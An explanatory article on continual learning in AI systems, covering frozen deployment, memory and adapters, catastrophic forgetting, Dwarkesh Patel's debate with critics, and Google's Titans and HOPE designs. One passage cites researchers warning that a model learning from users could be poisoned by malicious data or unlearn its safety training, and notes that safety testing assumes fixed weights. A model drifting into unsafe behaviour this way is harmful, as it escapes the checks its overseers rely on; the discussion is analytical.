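# Why AI developers want models that learn on the job, and which safety practices that would displace

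## Frozen models and the four ways an AI system can learn after release

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving from experience after its release, without losing what it learned before. A new employee who learns on Monday that the firm writes the day before the month in dates will still remember it months later, and will not have forgotten how to write a letter. Most large AI models can't learn this way, because their developers finish training them, test them, and then serve the same unchanging model to everyone. In a June 2025 blog post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck on the way to generally capable AI, and developers have commercial reasons to remove it. But many of the methods they use to check that a model is safe rely on the model staying the same.

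### What training changes, and when it stops

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network: a very long calculation that turns the text it receives into a prediction of the text that should follow. The weights are the numbers inside that calculation. Each one sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another, and together they determine how the model responds. They start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output falls from the desired one (the "loss"), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. In symbols, one step is

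θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. A large model goes through an enormous number of these steps.

Claude Opus 5, which the AI developer Anthropic launched on 24 July 2026 (*Release notes*, 2026), is a typical example of how developers train and test a model before release. According to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic first trained the network on a mixture of web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge, which for Opus 5 stops at May 2026. Anthropic then gave the model further training, called post-training, meant to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. During training, Anthropic saved checkpoints,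 which are copies of the weights at one moment, and tested several of them for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final checkpoint.

After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, an arrangement called frozen deployment. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for software developers, that each model name will refer to the same set of weights for as long as the name exists, and that any updated version will get a new name. The software around the model can still change, including the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and Anthropic warns that such changes occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Because the weights are fixed, a test of the final checkpoint is a test of the same weights every customer gets, and a good deal of safety work relies on this. The keynote *What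 happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model.

Developers improve their models by repeating the whole cycle, which has become short. Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 by 28 September, less than ten weeks after it released Opus 5. The company's larger Fable line first reached the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and its second upgrade followed exactly five months later (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Still, Opus 5 itself did not change in response to anything customers told it in August.

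### Four places to put a correction

Suppose a freight company writes 4 May 2026 as 04/05/2026, and its AI assistant reads this the American way, as 5 April. An employee corrects it. Where can the correction be stored?

A compact way to lay out the options comes from *Continual Learning in Token Space*, a summary of an article on agent memory, which describes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps, using software tools) as a pair (θ, C). Here θ is the model and C is its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Over a series of tasks T₁ to T_N, the aim of continual learning is to keep the average loss low:

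L = (1/N) Σ ℓ((Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ).

The subscripts on C and θ indicate that either the text or the weights may differ from one task to the next. This gives a system two broad ways to improve, each with a temporary or local version and a more far-reaching one.

| Route | What changes | Whom it affects | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | The text the model is reading | One conversation | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the window | Start a new session |
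| Agent memory | A stored note or file | Every session that loads the note, for one user or a team | Until someone edits or deletes the note | Delete the line or restore an older version |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | One customer | Until the customer replaces it or the developer retires the base model | Switch the adapter off |
| Shared weights | The model itself | Everyone who uses the model | Indefinitely, unless later training overwrites it | Return to an earlier checkpoint, which discards everything learned since |

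The easiest place for a model to learn is within the conversation itself. Each reply depends on all the text in the context window, so a sentence about dates near the top affects every later answer without changing the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces its first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Context windows have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a limit of 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly a dozen novels, for every model it compares. But each new session starts blank, so users and their colleagues have to repeat the same corrections.

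With agent memory, the assistant records the correction by adding a line such as "Dates: day first" to a file. The software that runs the assistant copies the file into the context window when the next session opens. If there are too many notes to load at once, the software searches them and loads only those that look relevant, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Transformer compares such an assistant to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison is fair, because a note does nothing unless the software fetches it and the model acts on it. *Continual Learning in Token Space* points out that people can also read the notes, compare versions, roll them back, delete them, or move them to another company's model.

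The freight company could instead collect a few thousand of its own documents and train an adapter on them. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank", or thickness, of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000, which is 1.6% as many. Google already offers this for its Gemini models through Vertex AI. Transformer likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of sticky notes.

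Once the adapter is in place, the assistant puts the day first without being told, and the rule takes up no room in the context window. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly. Removing only the date rule is much harder, because nobody can identify the particular numbers that encode it. An adapter also works only with the base model it was made for, so each new release requires training it again.

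Finally, the developer could train the correction into the weights that all its customers share. The ordinary release cycle already does this slowly when a developer has permission to train on what its users write. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, does it faster, retraining its model on users' reactions as often as every few hours. Sharing weights is attractive because one customer's lesson reaches everybody, but this causes problems with dates. A stronger habit of reading 04/05 as 4 May helps the freight company and its neighbours but causes errors for customers in Chicago. The model would also have to learn when the rule applies, and a single correction from one office contains very little information about that.

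### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a neural network on something new can make it lose earlier abilities, even when the new lesson suits everyone. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that it is no less inevitable in modern LLMs, and that some evidence suggests it may be worse in larger ones.

The formula for a training step shows why this happens. The step reduces the loss on the new examples, and nothing in it refers to the old ones. Its effect on the old loss is approximately

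change in L_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

When the old and new tasks pull the weights in similar directions, the product is positive and the old loss falls too, but when they pull in opposite directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises. The same weights take part in many abilities, such as recalling dates and using French grammar, so some of those pulls will conflict, and the harm adds up over thousands of steps. A well-trained model also starts close to the lowest old loss it can reach, so that loss has much more room to rise than to fall.

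Brains appear to avoid the problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers have cruder remedies. They can mix old training material in with the new, so that each training step also counts the model's errors on the old material. This works, but it takes computing time and requires a good sample of whatever the model must not lose. Transformer's claim that an update means retraining on everything the model already learned is too strong, given that the same article describes this kind of mixing. Developers can also use adapters, which leave the base model's weights unchanged, but the combined model can still be worse at other things while the adapter is switched on.

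In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say current LLMs are largely static because of catastrophic forgetting. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, so they are well placed to know, but there are probably other reasons too. A model that learned from all its users would also learn from malicious ones, and Goemans and colleagues warn that it could drift into unsafe behaviour because someone fed it poisoned data or because it accidentally unlearned its safety training. Choosing what to learn from is also difficult, because most conversations end without any clear sign of whether the assistant did well, and training on all of them can teach mistakes as easily as skills.

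### Does a notebook count as learning?

The recent essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, counts any agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. How effective a learner it is depends on how well it meets three criteria: it updates constantly and in ways that last, it gains useful knowledge and capabilities from those updates efficiently, without needing a vast number of examples, and it does not catastrophically forget what it could already do. An assistant falls short on the first if a correction disappears when the session closes, and on the third if a correction spoils its French.

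This definition does not specify what gets updated. Subramani and colleagues include weights, context and memory, as well as the agent's tools and the program that calls the model, both of which an agent can sometimes rewrite. They tested an earlier wording on a small group of AI safety researchers. Everyone who scored it gave it at least 5 out of 10, but two said it seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude an agent that writes its own skill files (stored instructions for a particular kind of task). The final version counts such files as an early and fairly weak form of continual learning.

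Not everyone would agree with that. Goemans and colleagues write that continual learning typically requires a model's parameters (its weights) to change over time. An article in Transformer treats learning as the updating of weights and everything else as a workaround. The same article quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling of existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The disagreement is partly about what the word "learning" means, but the more important question is whether notes can do the same job as weights. For a date format, they plainly can. It is less clear that they can for skills that are hard to write down, such as sensing which late shipment will turn into a dispute. Subramani and colleagues think some of these skills probably need weight updates, because current models are bad at handling large amounts of interrelated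 material in the context window.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares learning through the context window with learning through an adapter. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, including fixing faults in one code library and repairing queries to one financial database. The agent did the tasks in sequence and was scored on each before it could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. Without learning, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its own past attempts in the context window raised this to 49.4% under the best policy for choosing which attempts to keep. Adding an adapter, trained by rewarding attempts that did better than their group's average, raised it to 51.6%.

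Most of the benefit therefore came without changing the model's weights. That result may not generalize. It comes from one small model, and the study measured success on related tasks, not whether the agent kept its general abilities, so it provides little evidence about forgetting. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates did better than in-context learning on a different kind of task, following instructions under adversarial conditions.

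When Mirtaheri and colleagues read through the agent's attempts, they found that replayed experience saved it from looking up facts about its surroundings again, but that the agent also often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand. Training the adapter added only a small further gain, but it helped restore those checks. For the freight company, this would mean an assistant that not only remembers the house rule about dates but also notices when an invoice has come from an American supplier.

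## The argument that missing continual learning is the main barrier to useful AI workers

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for this view in June 2025, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He later defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work. Patel wrote that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He was disagreeing with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had argued on his podcast that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even without further progress, because the work is so valuable and data on it is fairly easy to collect.

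Some prominent researchers share his concern. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on his podcast some months later. In May 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where humans are furthest ahead of AI, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*

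### The June 2025 essay

Patel's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Employees are useful mainly because they improve. They build up context, examine their own failures and find small efficiencies as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A model keeps the abilities it had at release, however long a customer works with it.
3. Prompts, notes and custom training are poor substitutes for the way a person improves.
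4. Most office jobs depend on this kind of improvement.

Therefore, even strong models will not replace most office workers until they can learn on the job.

The essay relies mostly on Patel's own experience. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for producing his podcast. He asked models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting on Twitter, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and still hired a person to rewrite the transcripts.

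The co-written essays are the most informative of these trials. The model's suggestions were bad for roughly the first four paragraphs. After Patel rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, it began to make good suggestions for the next one. But it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He had a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which replaces a long session with a summary when the context window fills up. The agent would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

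Patel explains why better notes would not help by imagining saxophone lessons in which each student is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries to do better. Patel thinks no notes would ever be good enough, because people learn to play by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting.

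The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. But its students are complete beginners, while a language model starts with very broad knowledge, and much of what it lacks is information specific to the workplace. The model is more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who could learn a lot from a page of notes about how the band likes to play its ballads.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more practical objection in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a good collection of them and load it at the start of every session. The reasons for an optimization could go in code comments, where the agent would see them before changing anything. Mowshowitz calls the problem a "Skill Issue", meaning the user has not yet learned to use the tool well. This seems right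 about the essays but is less convincing as a general answer, because somebody has to notice what is worth saving. Patel's human editors noticed this for themselves, and he did not need to design a training exercise for each part of their work.

The essay also treats three claims as one, each stronger than the last. The first is that learning on the job is useful, which nobody in this debate denies. The second is that AI cannot do most jobs without it. The third is that the learning has to take place in the model's weights. Someone could agree that an assistant must learn the freight company's habits and still think that a file of notes is enough.

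### Why pay to teach a model Excel?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on how developers spend their money. He describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make whatever scored well more likely. A model might learn to navigate a web browser in one environment and to build financial models in Excel in another.

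Patel thinks this spending is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is close. He argues that training models in each skill beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't need a special training phase to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers have spent billions of dollars paying experts to write questions and example answers. Millidge took the need for so much effort as a sign that the models still lack the core of human learning.

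Patel accepts that for common tools such as browsers, it's more efficient to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. He thinks this fails for the large part of most jobs that is specific to one workplace. His example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for recognizing macrophages on slides prepared the way one particular lab does it, and then another for the lab's next small task. A human assistant can learn each task from a few words of feedback.

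Another reply is that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that humans have worked on for decades without success. He adds that an automated researcher would not need to make PowerPoint slides, so developers who pay to train models in PowerPoint must expect to need that skill for something else.

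The macrophage example is a good one, but the inference from spending is weaker than Patel makes it sound. A company that expected its models to learn on the job in three years would still have good reason to teach them Excel now, since customers will pay for it in the meantime. The spending does suggest that developers don't expect human-like learning within their next few releases.

Another possible explanation for why AI has replaced few workers is that firms are slow to adopt new technology, which Patel calls "cope". Companies already hire people, even though it is hard to tell who will be good and a bad choice is expensive. An AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and the company would already know how well other copies worked. But this comparison assumes that the AI can do the whole job. When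 it can do only half, the company has to reorganize the work around it, which takes time.

### Many copies that pool what they learn

Patel is pessimistic about models that can't learn on the job, but expects enormous effects from ones that can. A person who works as an accountant learns accounting, but a developer could run many thousands of copies of one model in different jobs and combine what they learn. That single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel thinks such a system might become superintelligent fairly quickly, even without further improvements to the underlying algorithms.

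The December essay gives a rough mechanism, which Patel credits to Millidge. Specialized agents would do jobs and return what they learned to a central "hive mind" model. That model would absorb the lessons in batches through distillation, a method of training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another. The lessons would end up in the weights that all customers share.

This might not produce a sudden leap. Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and the millionth would seldom see anything important that all the others had missed. He also expects continual learning to arrive in stages, as in-context learning did after GPT-3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a response that Mowshowitz reproduces, adds that progress would be slower if learning efficiently from small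 amounts of experience took a lot of computing power. The central model would also have the freight company's problem with dates, because some lessons apply in only one office.

### Is learning on the job necessary?

Mowshowitz rejects Patel's conclusion even assuming that models never gain the ability to learn on the job. He thinks models at the level of mid-2025 would have transformed the economy anyway, because firms would have reorganized work around what the models did well rather than giving up when an AI didn't fit neatly into a job designed for a human. The best reply is that Patel was making a narrower claim. He accepted that AI would automate many tasks but denied that this would make it an employee. That claim is compatible with an economy that changes a great deal while most people keep their jobs.

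Mowshowitz also thinks that Patel underestimates how much training people need. Many employees are not profitable for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency. A hundred hours of tinkering with prompts is very little by comparison. Firms might get much better results if they put as much effort into preparing an AI for one role as they put into training a junior employee. A reasonable reply is that much of an employee's training happens without anyone organizing it.

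Patel's estimate of less than 25% was conditional on AI progress stopping in June 2025. Progress continued, so later events can't directly refute the estimate, but they do bear on his diagnosis of what was holding AI back. By late 2026, AI agents are widely used and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the models doing most of this work have frozen weights. Greenblatt had predicted something like this in his response to the June essay. He thought that AI's performance on most useful tasks was limited by something other than a lack of learning on the job. In software, he wrote, AI could not yet match a human who had three hours to work, usually because models were bad at acting as agents or got confused. Developers have since made frozen models much better in both respects, so missing continual learning was not the main barrier for software tasks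 of up to a day.

This is a serious problem for the broad version of the argument, but less so for the narrow one. An employee does better on the hundredth day because of what they learned in the ninety-nine before it, and a one-day test cannot measure that improvement. Patel had also made an exception for software in 2025. He noted that software engineering is very text-based, and expected written summaries to be brittle in other fields.

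Patel conceded part of the point in June 2026, writing in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers' revenues suggest "enormous value" in training models on common tasks, even though the models learn much less efficiently than people do. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is at least 50,000 times as much, and perhaps a million times. But a developer pays for the training only once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. His remaining argument concerns jobs that regularly present problems unlike anything in the training data. He still counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028.

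In his next essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel tries to identify the limits of this kind of training. He asks why AI had progressed so much more slowly at using computers than at writing code, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website. He thinks part of the reason is that a skill must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that thousands of copies can practise it at once in identical simulations. A developer can give a thousand agents the same software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout.

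Developers can get around this by building imitation websites, but they can't do the same for winning a court case, running a business or getting a candidate elected. One attempt may take months or years, and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed to find out which decision mattered. An AI would have to learn a lot from a few real attempts, which researchers call sample efficiency. Patel now treats sample efficiency and continual learning as closely connected problems, since a system that learns on the job never has much data to learn from.

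This argument is better than the one he made in 2025 because it identifies particular kinds of work and explains why more of the usual training would not prepare models for them. It also applies to fewer kinds of work. Running for office is not a typical white-collar job, and nobody in this debate has measured how much ordinary office work resembles it. The evidence so far suggests that some work requires learning on the job, but that AI workers can be very useful without it.

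### Do the weights have to change?

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert objects that Patel is asking for the wrong kind of machine. He compares today's AI developers to aircraft makers who have given up on building a bird and are trying to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737 as quickly as they can. He argues that models already pick up subtle context quickly, and he expects better reasoning, longer context and smarter retrieval of old material to provide the remaining improvements.

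Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, has estimated how much context that would take. If an agent records its work as screenshots, 1 million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer use, 10 million cover about six hours, and 10 billion cover about eight months. If text and audio capture enough of the job, around 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. So the most optimistic version of Lambert's plan needs a context window about 40 times as long as the 1 million tokens that Anthropic's models offer, and a version based on screenshots needs one about 10,000 times as long.

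Long context windows also take a lot of memory. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token so that it can refer back to that token later. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token. Patel gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, whose cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. At 40 million tokens, that comes to nearly 13 terabytes, or about 90 times the size of the model's weights. Newer techniques compress the cache or let the model consult only parts of it, so this figure is not a fixed limit. But it shows why an agent can't simply keep everything it has seen in its context window.

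A model may not need to change its weights to learn on the job. In February 2026 the AI policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that two new coding agents had changed his mind about how hard continual learning was. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier work for similar ones. It might notice that a dataset had needed an unexpected preparation step two months before, and plan for that step this time. A human engineer would learn this over weeks on the job, and Ball saw no reason to deny that the agent had learned it too. The agent did this by loading only the few relevant files, with no change to its weights.

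The best reply to Ball is that programmers leave unusually good records. Old code, comments and error messages are all text that an agent can search, but the biologist's sense of what a macrophage looks like on her lab's slides is not written down. Looking up a fact is also different from getting better at a skill, although Ball's example suggests that much of what we call experience consists of facts.

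Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, went further the same month and argued that in-context learning is almost all that AI needs, because the key-value cache makes a model behave as if its weights had been updated. He also thought that leaving the weights alone avoids awkward privacy questions about models that permanently remember users' data. He saw little to gain from going beyond in-context learning as long as developers release better models every few months. That February, Mowshowitz made the related point that a firm that doesn't want to retrain with each new release has to stay one model behind.

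These are good reasons for a company to prefer notes, but they do not show that notes can do everything. A new release is better at work in general but still lacks information about any particular customer. A firm that keeps its records can train the new model on them, so the obstacle to repeating the work is its price. Privacy is a reason for developers to avoid changing the weights even if doing so would make the model better at its job. Hammond himself qualified his claim with "almost", and he expected researchers to look for ways to turn a session's cache into a small change to the weights, so that the next session could begin with an empty context window and a slightly improved model.

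Patel still thinks the weights must change. In August 2026 he repeated the saxophone analogy in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, and wrote that an AI limited to passing itself written notes will not do whole jobs as well as a human. He had given two stronger reasons in June. The first is that people compress their experience into intuitions instead of keeping a transcript of every working day, and he believes this compression helps them apply it to new cases. The second is that lessons kept in one customer's context window don't help anyone else. Developers use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, by his figures, and at present almost none of that work improves the model. This second reason is about what developers would gain by pooling lessons, so a customer who only wants its own assistant to improve may not care about it.

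Training a model on its experience is difficult. The software engineer Sean Goedecke asks why he can't have a version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that gets better at his own code over time, and answers that the hard part is changing a model in ways that make it better rather than worse. He says more data and computing power don't guarantee steady improvement, though many people assume they do. Patel makes a similar point about the simplest method, training the model to predict everything that happened in a session: nobody gets better at a job by memorizing the transcript of each day.

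He puts more hope in on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of the same model. Only one copy, the teacher, has a long session of work in its context window, including all the corrections. The other copy, the student, attempts a task, and at each token the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas ordinary RL often gives a single score for a whole attempt. It also does not require a program that can tell whether the job went well.

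The method works only if the teacher has learned the right lessons from its context window. Better in-context learning would therefore make it easier to produce the weight updates that Patel wants, even though Lambert and Hammond expect it to make such updates largely unnecessary.

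## Google's Titans and Nested Learning, designs that update themselves during use

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees with Patel that the weights should eventually change. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz's interview with him at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and the first candidate he named was continual learning. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that adapts its assistant to each user, and he called it "baby steps". He said an assistant would ideally have something that "actually changes the model over time", rather than only holding a user's data in its context window, but that nobody had yet worked out how to do that.

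Hassabis said much the same at the India AI Impact Summit on 18 February. *Why today's AI falls short of true general intelligence* (Gaurav, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers train their systems and then put them out into the world "kind of frozen". He wanted systems to keep learning online from experience and adapt to the person and task in front of them. DeepMind's game-playing programs had already learned on top of what they knew, but he told Kantrowitz that games are much easier than the real world.

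Google's best-known published work on this problem comes from another part of the company, Google Research. Its two main designs, Titans and Nested Learning, change some of a network's weights while the network is in use.

### How Titans learns while it reads

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which process the text in the context window using attention, a mechanism that compares each token with every earlier one. This is precise but takes a lot of computation, since doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Designs that need less computation compress everything read so far into a summary of fixed size, and they lose a lot of information when the text is long.

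Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a paper first published in December 2024, combine the two approaches. Attention handles the recent text. A small second network, the memory, stores older material in its own weights, and these weights keep changing while the model reads. For each piece of text, the process works like this:

1. Two fixed tables of weights convert the text into a "key" and a "value", both lists of numbers. The key is a cue, and the value is what the memory should return when it gets that cue.
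2. The memory M takes the key k and produces a guess at the value v. The loss is the squared error, ‖M(k) − v‖².
3. The program calculates the gradient of this loss, which shows how the memory's weights would have to change to improve the guess. The researchers call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the memory's guess is far off.
4. The program weakens everything already in the memory slightly, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

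To retrieve something later, the model gives the memory a new cue and uses the answer, without changing any weights. The update rule has two lines:

S_t = μS_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(M_{t−1})

M_t = (1 − α)M_{t−1} + S_t

Here ℓ is the loss, η is the step size and α is the share of the old memory that fades at each step. The term μS_{t−1} carries over part of the previous change. The researchers added it because important details often follow a surprising event without being surprising themselves. If a customer reports a lost shipment, for example, the container number in the next line is worth storing too.

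Suppose the memory, M, is a single number that starts at 0, the correct value is 1, and the step size is 0.25, with no carry-over or fading for now. The loss is (M − 1)², so the gradient is 2(M − 1). The gradient starts at −2, so the memory rises by 0.25 × 2, to 0.5. When the same text repeats, the gradient is only −1, and the memory rises to 0.75. A third repetition would add 0.125. But if the correct value were −1 the third time, the gradient would be 3.5 and the memory would drop by 0.875, seven times as far. With fading included and α at 0.1, the memory would also lose a tenth of its contents at each step, so 0.75 would fade to 0.675 before the new change was added.

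In the real system, the network sets new values of μ, η and α for each token. It can set α close to 1 to clear the memory when the subject changes, or close to 0 to keep everything. It learns how to choose these values, and so how to memorize, during ordinary training before release, but it does the memorizing during use.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million parameters (weights). In one test, a model had to find a single word hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. The best version of Titans found it 95.2% of the time, while three earlier designs that compress their input all scored zero. When the researchers removed the fading term, which makes the memory module forget, the module's accuracy on long documents fell from 92.7% to 85.6%, presumably because old material crowded out the new.

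The Titans paper promised results from larger models in its next version and said the team intended to release its code soon. In October 2025, *Titans Revisited*, an independent attempt to rebuild the system, reported that the missing code and several unclear design choices made the original results difficult to reproduce.

### How long the memory lasts

A year after the paper appeared, Google presented Titans on its research blog together with a broader framework called MIRAS. The Decoder's *Google outlines MIRAS and Titans, a possible path toward continuously learning AI* describes both as aimed at models that keep learning during use. That is accurate, but according to *ATLAS* (2025), the same Google group's follow-up to Titans, typically no lasting learning or skill carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared. The group therefore prefers the term "test time memorization"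 to "test time training".

Titans therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the four routes for storing a correction. It changes weights, as an adapter does, but the change lasts only about as long as text in a context window. If the freight company's assistant used Titans, it could learn on the first page of a long contract that the day comes first in dates, and still apply the rule hundreds of pages later. The next morning, with its memory cleared, it would read 04/05 as 5 April again.

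The update rule doesn't require the provider to clear the memory, so the provider could save each customer's memory weights overnight and load them again in the morning. But the fading term would gradually weaken old lessons as new text arrived, and Google trained these models on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, which is very different from a year of separate jobs. The tests in the *Titans* paper covered language, long documents, DNA and forecasting, but none measured whether a model was better at its work after a month.

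### Nested Learning and HOPE

Google announced its second design on 7 November 2025. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observe that the parts of a transformer adapt to new information at two extreme speeds. Attention takes in each new token immediately but loses it when the context ends. The feedforward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change after training. Partly inspired by the brain's fast and slow rhythms, the researchers wanted a range of speeds in between.

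"Nested Learning" proposes a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Each block adds up the changes computed from the last C tokens and applies them together, with a larger C for slower blocks. Suppose a fast block updates every 500 tokens and a slow one every 2,000. Over an 8,000-token document, the fast block changes 16 times and the slow one four times. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it learned, while the slow one retains it for longer. If the fast block loses something, it can recover part of it from the slow one.

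The researchers combined this chain with a modified version of Titans to make a model called HOPE. HOPE replaces the tables that produce keys and values, which are fixed during use in Titans, with small memories that change as the model reads. The parts that set the step size and the rate of forgetting are also memories of this kind. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a later paper that applies this idea to image models, counts five linked memories. Google calls HOPE self-modifying because it changes both what it has stored and how it learns.

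The researchers trained HOPE from scratch at 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared it with ten other designs. The table gives four of the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in a set of Wikipedia articles, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning.

| Model | Perplexity, 760M | Accuracy, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B | Accuracy, 1.3B |
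|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ (a strong standard transformer) | 24.18 | 50.1% | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| Samba (part attention, part compressed summary) | 21.07 | 51.5% | 16.15 | 54.5% |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7% | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| HOPE | 18.68 | 52.3% | 14.39 | 58.0% |

HOPE had the best average at both sizes, and its lead over the standard transformer grew from about 2 percentage points at the smaller size to nearly 5 at the larger. That is encouraging, but the larger models also had more training data (100 billion tokens instead of 30 billion), and two sizes are too few to show a trend. By Patel's figures, 100 billion tokens is at most a hundredth of what a leading model trains on. The scores show that HOPE is a good small language model, which is necessary for any other use, but they are weak evidence about whether it can learn on the job.

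The standard transformer was still better than HOPE at exact recall, beating it on all six short recall tasks by 0.8 to 25.4 percentage points. When a 16,000-token text contained several labelled items and the model had to find the right one, the transformer succeeded 61.4% of the time and HOPE 14.8%. This gap would matter to a freight company whose assistant has to get container numbers exactly right. The likely remedy is to keep attention and add the multi-speed blocks to it. The researchers tested this combination, and it scored 60.8% on the 16,000-token task.

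### Did HOPE learn continually?

Three of the experiments relate more directly to continual learning. For these, Behrouz and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3 models, the larger of which has 8 billion parameters. They made the feedforward blocks update at different speeds and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens.

In the first experiment, the models learned to sort text into a growing number of categories, such as 77 kinds of question from a bank's customers. The modified models were more accurate than ordinary Llama models that learned from their context windows. They also beat two methods designed for continual learning, including elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

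In the second experiment, the models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. An ordinary model did reasonably well when it learned only one of the languages, but when it learned both in sequence, its performance fell to roughly where it had been before it was given the material. The modified models did better with each extra level of memory. With three extra levels, the model that learned both languages came close to the ordinary model's performance on each one separately.

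Models with more levels also did better in a third set of tests, on long medical records and research papers. When even the slowest block updated often, the model adapted more readily but its long-term memory got worse.

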